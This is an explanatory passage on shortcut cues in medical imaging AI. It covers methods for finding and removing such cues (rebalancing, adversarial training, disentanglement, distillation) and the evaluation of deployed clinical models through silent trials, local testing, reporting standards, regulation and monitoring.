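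Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, searched for shortcut cues inside RAD-DINO, a network that processes chest X-rays. They used an autoencoder with 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at once, and kept the 120 that best separated patients with a pneumothorax from the others. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described what each feature highlighted and scored from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a spurious cue. Claude had no labels showing which X-rays contained chest drains, but the features it scored highly included drains, ECG leads, printed text and image borders.

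The researchers used the highest-scoring features to work out how RAD-DINO's output changes when these cues are present. They then trained a pneumothorax classifier on data in which all patients with a pneumothorax, and no others, had a drain. During training, they penalized the classifier for depending on those changes in RAD-DINO's output.

Accuracy was measured separately for sick and healthy patients with and without drains. In the worst of these four groups, an ordinary classifier was right 33.3% of the time and one trained on balanced data was right 56.0% of the time. Several of the corrected classifiers did at least as well as the one trained on balanced data.

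This is a promising way to find cues, but it doesn't yet produce a good pneumothorax detector. Random guessing would be right half the time in every group, so 56.0% is still poor. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes the accuracy of a single run by four percentage points. The method also made some use of drain labels, because the researchers measured the cues' effect on 600 X-rays balanced by disease and drain, and chose the model's settings with a validation set balanced the same way.

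### Rebalancing the training data

Once developers have identified a cue, the simplest remedy is to change how often the model sees each kind of case. Suppose that 1,000 training images include 475 sick patients with the cue and 475 healthy patients without it. Only 25 sick patients lack the cue and only 25 healthy patients have it. The cue alone then gives

AUROC = ½(1 + 0.95 − 0.05) = 0.95

If the developer shows the model each of the 50 exceptions 19 times as often, the cue becomes equally common among sick and healthy patients, and its AUROC drops to 0.5. However, repeating the same 50 images may lead the model to memorise them. Some of the COVID-19 datasets contain no exceptions, so the developer has nothing to repeat.

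### Adversarial training and disentanglement

Other methods change the model's representation, the list of numbers from which it makes its final prediction. Adversarial training tries to make the cue unreadable there. One classifier predicts the disease from the representation while a second predicts the cue. Müller and Berens give the objective as

L = L(disease) − λ × L(cue)

where L(disease) and L(cue) are the errors of the two classifiers, and λ sets how much weight the cue receives. Training adjusts the network that produces the representation to make L as small as possible, which requires a small error on the disease and a large one on the cue. Meanwhile, it adjusts the cue classifier to make its own error small, so that this classifier picks up any trace of the cue that remains.

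Developers can train a classifier to recognise the cue and train the rest of the model to hide it at the same time, by reversing a gradient. In ordinary training, the gradient of the error passes back through the network and determines how each weight should change to reduce that error. A gradient reversal layer sits between the representation and the cue classifier. It passes the representation on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by a negative number, −λ. The cue classifier therefore gets better at recognising the cue, while the layers before it change to make the cue harder to recognise. Without the reversal, the same design would make the cue easier to recognise, which is one way to produce the range of models required for the test by Brown and colleagues. Santosh and colleagues used adversarial training on human rights judgments, where it hardly changed the score.

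Feature disentanglement keeps the information about the cue but separates it from the rest. The developer splits the representation into a part *z*₁, which predicts the disease, and a part *z*₂, which predicts the cue. The objective includes a penalty, D, for any statistical dependence between the two parts:

L = ½[L(disease) + L(cue)] + λ × D(*z*₁, *z*₂)

Müller and Berens compared three versions of D. Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in *z*₁ also tend to be far apart in *z*₂, and it is zero only if the two parts are independent. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, but estimating it requires an extra network. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the distributions of the two parts differ. It seems a poor fit for the task, since the two parts have the same distribution when one is a copy of the other.

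### Learning from an unbiased teacher

Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to guide the training of another, the student. Boland and colleagues trained a teacher on a fifth of the data, chosen to be free of the cue, and a student on the rest, where the cue was linked to the disease. They trained the student to reduce both its ordinary error and its difference from the teacher. They measured that difference at probes in the intermediate layers as well as in the final answer, because cues can take effect at different depths.

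The researchers measured the gap between the share of sick patients detected when the cue followed the training pattern and the share detected when it did not. A gap of 0 means the cue made no difference, and 1 is the largest possible. The table shows their results on CheXpert when the artificial cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of the student's training images.

| Training | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
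|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the added cue | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary, with the cue | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Optimised for the worst group | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Distillation, with the cue | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Distillation worked about as well when the cue matched the diagnosis in every image, a case where rebalancing cannot help. The gaps were 0.38, 0.08 and 0.04. The student needs no labels for the cue, but someone has to find enough clean images to train the teacher.

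That was easy in this experiment because the researchers had added the cues themselves. The teacher's X-rays had no added noise or squares, but the selection described in the paper did not exclude images with chest drains. Drains are used to treat pneumothorax, the condition the models had to detect, so the teacher may have relied on them and passed this real shortcut on to the student.

### How the methods compare

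In their benchmark, published in February 2026, Müller and Berens tested rebalancing, adversarial training and disentanglement on three datasets. They trained the models on images in which the cue matched the label 95% of the time. For chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. For retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen (deposits beneath the retina) and the cue was an artificial filter. The third dataset, of handwritten digits, gave broadly similar results.

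The table gives AUROCs on balanced test sets, where the cue was unrelated to the disease, and on reversed ones, where it usually pointed to the wrong answer. The last column shows how often a new classifier identified the patient's sex from the part of the representation used to predict the disease. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, reversed | Retina, reversed | Sex identified |
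|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |
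| Mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

On the chest X-rays, rebalancing did about as well as any of the more complicated methods. Adding distance correlation helped more on the retinal scans, raising the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98. Mutual information did nearly as well without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

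The last column also shows that being able to read a cue from inside a model is poor evidence that the model uses it as a shortcut. Sex was about equally easy to identify after rebalancing (67%) and after adversarial training (69%), but reversing the cue lowered the AUROC by only 0.04 after rebalancing and by 0.19 after adversarial training.

The cue in these tests was strong, and the researchers had labelled it in every training image. Many cues in real data are weaker, as chest tubes were in the Munich X-rays. When Müller and Berens weakened the link, the methods helped little or not at all on the digits and the retinal scans, although several still helped on the chest X-rays. The researchers justify their choice of 95% by citing the COVID-19 datasets, where the link between source and diagnosis was at least as strong.

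### Removing the hospital from tissue slides

In pathology, adversarial training has removed much of the hospital's signature with little apparent loss of performance. In *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, Zhang and Luber (2025) tried to weaken the kind of signature that PathoROB measures. Rather than retrain any foundation model, they added a small network that transforms the embeddings, and trained it with a disease classifier and, behind a gradient reversal layer, a hospital classifier.

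The test used breast cancer slides from four hospitals, and the task was to tell ductal from lobular tumours. For the foundation model UNI, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for identifying the cancer type fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The share of ductal-lobular pairs ranked in the wrong order still roughly doubled, from 1.8% to 3.9%, but the scores varied by more than this between rounds of testing, so the loss may be due to chance.

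The hospital signature was harder to remove from some models than others. After training, the hospital AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.76 across the 11 models. Phikon-v2's started at 0.992 and was still 0.763.

A low score for the hospital classifier doesn't always mean the signature is gone. For a model called MUSK, the classifier's AUROC was exactly 0.5000 in every round, as it would be if the classifier gave every patch the same score. A classifier that does this can't show how much information is left. Training a new classifier on the finished representation, as Müller and Berens did, is a more reliable check. In their benchmark, the new classifier still identified the patient's sex 69% of the time after adversarial training.

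The cancer types may also have been unusually easy to tell apart. Zhang and Luber kept only the patches that another foundation model, CONCH, had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, which left 4,029 of the roughly 40,000 they had sampled. On harder patches, removing the hospital's signature might reduce performance more. The UNI scores are also for new slides from the same four hospitals. According to the paper's abstract, performance held up or improved at unseen hospitals, which is more relevant to how well a model would work elsewhere.

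### What limits removal

Most of these methods require developers to know the cue and label it in the training data. Boland and colleagues note that hospitals record such details inconsistently and that collecting reliable labels across many institutions would be extremely expensive. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to a different shortcut after developers remove one cue, as the knee X-ray models did.

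Removing a cue can also remove medical evidence. Boland and colleagues point out that disentanglement often assumes the cue is irrelevant to the task, which may not be true. For example, many diseases become more common with age, and age also changes how organs look on a scan. A model trained to ignore every sign of age may also lose some signs of disease. The benchmark's balanced test sets would not fully reveal this loss, because they are built so that the cue carries no information about the diagnosis.

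A correction can also stop working when the model moves to another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that may use race, sex or age as shortcuts. They trained models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, as Trafton reports for MIT News in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Most of the models were more accurate for some patient groups than for others. These gaps were largest in the models that could best predict patients' demographic traits, which suggests that the models used those traits as shortcuts but doesn't prove it.

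Yang and colleagues then tried two corrections. One trained the models to do better in the group where they performed worst, and the other used adversarial training to remove demographic information. Both reduced the gaps on new X-rays from the Boston hospital without much loss of overall performance. On data from five other sources, overall accuracy remained high, but some of the corrected models again had large gaps between groups. Trafton reports that the adversarially trained models were slightly fairer on data from these other sources than those trained to improve their worst group.

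## Judging systems that are in use

A hospital considering an AI tool usually has the tool's score on past records. Even if the developers removed the shortcut cues they found, that score doesn't show how well the tool will work on the hospital's own patients next month.

### What a score on past records leaves open

Researchers normally train and test a model on a research database, but a model in use has to read live records. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe a system for running models on live records at Stanford, and warn that some items that seem available in the research database may be inaccessible when the model needs them.

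An input can also be missing because no doctor has yet had a reason to order the test that a model relies on. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* points out that such gaps may occur where staff or resources are stretched and problems go unrecognised, which is where a warning would help most. Researchers may also develop or evaluate a model only on patients who had a particular test, although the hospital wants to use the model on everyone. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) examines how this selection affects a model's performance in the wider population.

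A model's inputs can change without any record of the change in a patient's file. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* (van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a laboratory that replaces its machine for measuring a thyroid hormone. The normal range is 7 to 16 units on the old machine and 11 to 21 on the new one, so a result of 10 goes from normal to low. A model trained on the old machine's values would misjudge patients as soon as the laboratory switched. Measured levels of a common tumour marker also differ between machines, and are about 25% lower on one manufacturer's than on another's.

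The score also leaves open whether the output tells staff anything new, as the sepsis alerts showed.

### Outside tests or repeated local tests

Researchers disagree about what further testing a hospital should ask for. Many medical journals want results from other institutions, and Marconi and Cabitza (2025) recommend such tests to estimate how a model will perform in varied real-world settings.

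Outside tests are useful mainly because a cue can be stable within one source, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, so a test on data from that source may miss it. They also help hospitals that see too few cases to run a useful test themselves.

In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) use an imagined example to defend models that work only locally. Hospital A builds a model to find patients at risk of a contagious bowel infection, and a study there shows that it helps to prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts the model and it fails, because hospital A had a policy on antibiotic use that hospital B lacked. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using it. They argue that a model built to work everywhere often does only moderately well, or badly, at each site.

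Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. They note that researchers often choose outside datasets because the data are available, rather than because they resemble the model's intended patients. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, since patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those places.

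The two approaches catch different cues.

| Cue | Test at other hospitals | Repeated test at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of a scanner or site | Found if its link to disease differs there | Missed until the local link changes |
| Effect of a local policy | Found if policies differ | Missed until the policy changes |
| Chest drain or test order | Missed if doctors there act in the same way | Missed while practice stays the same |
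| Code added after discharge | Missed if the test uses finished records | Found if the model runs on live records |

Cues that come from ordinary medical practice can therefore escape both kinds of test.

In practice the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Futoma and colleagues accept that only data from several centres can confirm that a model works at a new institution, and that a model meant to reveal how a disease works should not depend on local practice. Youssef and colleagues in effect propose an outside test at every hospital that adopts the model, repeated over time. Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to measure how much performance varies between places and to keep monitoring it. That variation is more useful to a hospital buying a product than a single outside score. If a model scored between 0.65 and 0.90 at ten hospitals, the average of 0.80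 is little help in predicting how it will do at an eleventh, which will still need its own test.

### Freezing the inputs

Before a local test, the evaluator fixes the model version, the alert threshold and the patient group. At each prediction, the system saves a time-stamped copy of the inputs, since staff may correct or add to the record later.

The evaluator should also find out why each important input was recorded. A potassium level may come from a routine morning blood test, which most inpatients have, or from a test requested only because a doctor was worried about the patient.

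### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data while its output stays hidden from the staff treating the patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict which would need surgery for a blockage. The developers had trained it on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients, and the first silent trial added 523 scans from 150 patients.

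| Test | AUROC | Blocked kidneys flagged | Other kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans after a change of file format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first trial, the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and more of the blockages were on the right side, but a version that took age and side into account reached an AUROC of only 0.51. Most of the problem was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.84.

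The format was probably not a shortcut cue, since the sick and healthy patients in the training data had the same type of image. Even so, no test on the original images could have revealed the fault. A good AUROC is also not enough. In the third row of the table, the model again ranked the kidneys well, but at its fixed threshold it would have flagged about three quarters of those that did not need surgery.

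The study's patient table shows that one cue, whether a kidney's swelling had been measured, did disappear after training. In the training data, 96% of the blocked kidneys and 42% of the others had a recorded measurement, which works out to an AUROC of 0.77 for the yes/no cue alone. In the first silent trial, staff had measured almost every kidney, and the same calculation gives 0.50. The model read only images and recovered once the format was right, so it does not seem to have depended on this cue, but a model trained on the written record easily could have.

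Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models at Stanford for five weeks in early 2023 without showing clinicians the predictions. Each model predicted whether a blood test would come back abnormal when a clinician signed the order. All 12 had a lower AUROC in live use than on past records. The drop ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium (from 0.79 to 0.71) and averaged about 0.05. The past records ended in 2021, so some of the drop may reflect changes over time. Some may also come from inputs the live system could not supply. Computing for the trial cost less than $300, though a hospital also needs specialists to connect the model to its records.

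A silent trial also shows how common the outcome is among the patients the tool will be used on. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes X-ray models that ran silently in a hospital for about a month in 2020. Patients deteriorated after 10.1% of the 375 examinations, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set. If a tool flags 80% of such cases and gives no alert for 80% of the others, this drop reduces the proportion of alerts that are correct from about 50% to 31%, even though the tool's AUROC does not change.

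### Patients nobody has diagnosed yet

A model in a silent trial can see doctors' orders and treatments, just as it can in old records. The evaluator therefore has to report separate results for patients not yet diagnosed or treated. If the model reads single X-rays, this can mean separately scoring those that show no chest drain. If the condition develops over days, it means choosing an event that marks when staff recognised the problem and counting only predictions made before it.

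*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* lists several possible markers for the cut-off: a note of suspicion, an order for a test, the start of treatment or a recorded diagnosis. The choice of marker can move the cut-off by days, so the evaluator should choose one in advance and repeat the analysis with others.

The same paper sets out a stricter test for any claim that a model detects a change before staff do. For patients recovering from pancreatic surgery, for example, reviewers see only what the record contained at a given time, such as 06:00 on the third day, and judge whether the patient has departed from the expected recovery. They don't know the model's output or what happened later, and they repeat the judgment for later times.

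The value of an alert depends on when it comes. In an invented case, the reviewers see no departure at 06:00 but see one at 12:00, and the surgeon orders a scan at 20:00.

| Time of alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 04:00 | A forecast, because the record did not yet show a change |
| 09:00 | Unclear, because the change became visible at some point between 06:00 and 12:00 |
| 14:00 | Six hours ahead of the surgeon's order |
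| 21:00 | Too late to tell staff that something was wrong |

If a nurse had written down a concern at 13:00, the 14:00 alert would have been an hour late by that marker. An evaluator can easily create or remove a lead by choosing a different marker. The paper proposes the method but reports no trial of it, and using it would take a lot of skilled reviewers' time.

### A comparison with clinicians' own judgement

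To find out what a model adds, the evaluator can ask the treating doctor or nurse to estimate the patient's risk before anyone sees the model's output. The evaluator can then compare the staff's estimates alone with those estimates combined with the model's. Suppose staff and model each have an AUROC of 0.80. Combining the two will hardly improve on 0.80 if the model mostly reflects what staff already suspect, but could do much better if the model makes different mistakes.

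If doctors' opinions also serve as the correct answers, comparing a model with doctors can measure agreement but can't show that the model detects something they miss. A 2025 review of eye-imaging devices, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, found that 22% of 131 studies compared a device with human performance without any other reference standard.

### Effects on care

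An accurate model helps patients only if staff do something useful with its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running, in which staff don't see the output, cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload. Measuring that effect requires a trial in which some staff see the output and others do not.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) took one system through all these phases in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*. The system uses a language model to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. On 263 past notes, its F1 for detecting current side effects was 0.92. During three months of silent running on 884 new notes, its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores also cover labels for each side effect's cause and certainty, so the size of the drop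 is uncertain.

In the last phase, 17 research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. With it, the median time per note fell from 7.1 to 4.0 minutes. Staff also got all the details of a case right more often, although the confidence interval almost included no effect, and the accuracy of their severity grades did not clearly change. Agreement among staff rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Higher agreement is weak evidence of better work, because people who accept the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong.

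Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 randomised trials, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive result on their main measure. The true success rate may be lower, since researchers are less likely to publish disappointing trials. A positive trial shows that the tool helped under the trial's conditions, which may not last, but the model may still rely on shortcut cues.

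### Reporting standards

Reporting standards for research papers make cues easier to spot, but they do not require the tests described here. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model, replaced a 2015 version in 2024. Researchers who follow it state how and when they measured each input, and how users should handle inputs that are missing or of poor quality. A reader could then notice that a model predicting deaths in hospital used codes recorded after discharge, but researchers can complete every item honestly and still report an inflated score.

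PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a study of a prediction model is trustworthy. It has 16 questions about the model's development and 18 about its evaluation. The original PROBAST, from 2019, already included questions about whether every input would be available when the model was needed and whether the outcome was defined without using the inputs. Anyone who answered the second question honestly would have found the flaw in the kidney disease models that used creatinine, which is also used to define the disease.

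### American and European rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell AI software that counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers test a device on data independent of its training data, report results for patient subgroups and explain how they will monitor performance. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

In December 2024, the agency also issued final guidance on planned changes. A maker can describe future updates in advance, including how it will test them and their likely effects, and then make those updates without a new application each time. Youssef and colleagues want models to adapt to each hospital, and such a plan is one way for a company to adapt them legally.

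The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and AI that helps judges interpret facts and law. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and makers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

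Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as those in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act does not require a silent trial or a test at an outside hospital. Its requirement for representative data would count against a COVID-19 dataset assembled from unrelated sources. The requirement would do less to stop a model from using chest drains to identify collapsed lungs, because a dataset in which most patients with a collapsed lung have a drain may represent the hospital's X-rays quite accurately.

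### What makers of AI tools disclose

The public evidence on authorised devices is limited. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. For 126 of them, the public summaries described only tests on past data, and for 93 they did not mention testing at more than one site.

The more recent review of eye-imaging devices covered 36 products on the market. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence of how well they worked, and eight had only one validation study. Of the 131 studies the review found, 50 (38%) were independent of the manufacturer. Only 35 studies reported which version of the model they had tested, so a hospital often can't tell whether the results apply to the version on sale. Makers may have given regulators unpublished evidence, but that does not help a hospital that wants to check for a particular cue.

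Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, looked at more than 50 such models and found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. For a third, the evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets, and 9.8% had results on data from external sites. Xian and colleagues consider consistent performance a weak guarantee because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. If the datasets share a cue, a model can score consistently by relying on it.

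In the review by Phuntsho and colleagues, only 10 of 705 studies reported whether a model's predicted risks matched the actual rates or how uncertain its predictions were. A change in a cue can make predicted risks inaccurate even when the model still ranks patients in the same order.

### Monitoring after release

Once a tool is in use, the hospital can watch for changes in the data and in the tool's errors. Changes in the data show up sooner because nobody has to wait for the outcome. Useful figures include the share of patients with each important input, the share of missing values, the mix of scanners and the number of alerts. The hospital also needs a list of new machines, software updates and policy changes, because patients' files do not record them.

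These figures can stay the same even after a cue has stopped working. Suppose a tenth of patients are sick, and 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy carry a cue. Then 17% of all patients carry the cue, and it predicts sickness with an AUROC of 0.85. If a new policy gives every patient the cue, that share rises to 100% and the hospital sees the change at once. But if the policy spreads the cue evenly, so that 17% of the sick and 17% of the healthy carry it, the AUROC falls to 0.50 while the overall share and the number of alerts stay the same. The hospital can then detect the fall only by checking which patients turned out to be sick.

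The hospital therefore also has to compare predictions with outcomes, preferably by subgroup. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a paper on brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, recommends monitoring performance in subgroups and tracking changes in scanners and patients. If errors rise only on images from a new scanner, the model may have depended on a feature of the old one. Kwong and colleagues checked their final model on each of the three makes of ultrasound machine in use and found AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93.

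Small subgroups make such figures unreliable from month to month. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that collected results monthly for 1,052 admissions, or about 175 a month. If a subgroup made up a tenth of those admissions, its monthly figure would be based on about 17 or 18 admissions.

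Outcomes can also take a long time to appear. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days can't be fully scored until at least 30 days after discharge. The need for kidney surgery may become clear only after months of scans, and a hospital could use a failing model throughout that time.

The tool can also change the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. If staff act on the alerts and prevent half of these cases, only 30 patients deteriorate. The share of correct alerts then appears to drop from 60% to 30%, although the model is as accurate as before. With sepsis, the model can instead appear more accurate than it is, because treatment given after an alert can make a patient more likely to be labelled as having sepsis.

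Corbin and colleagues describe another version of the problem, in which a model might discourage doctors from ordering blood tests whose results it can predict with confidence. Those tests then disappear from the data, the remaining ones are harder to predict, and the measured score goes down.

Retraining the model on such data could make it worse, because it might learn that the patients it used to flag tend to do well, much as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective. Corbin and colleagues suggest hiding the output for a random subset of patients and using statistical weights to estimate the model's true performance. This works only if the hospital is willing to withhold alerts, which is easier to justify while nobody knows whether they help.
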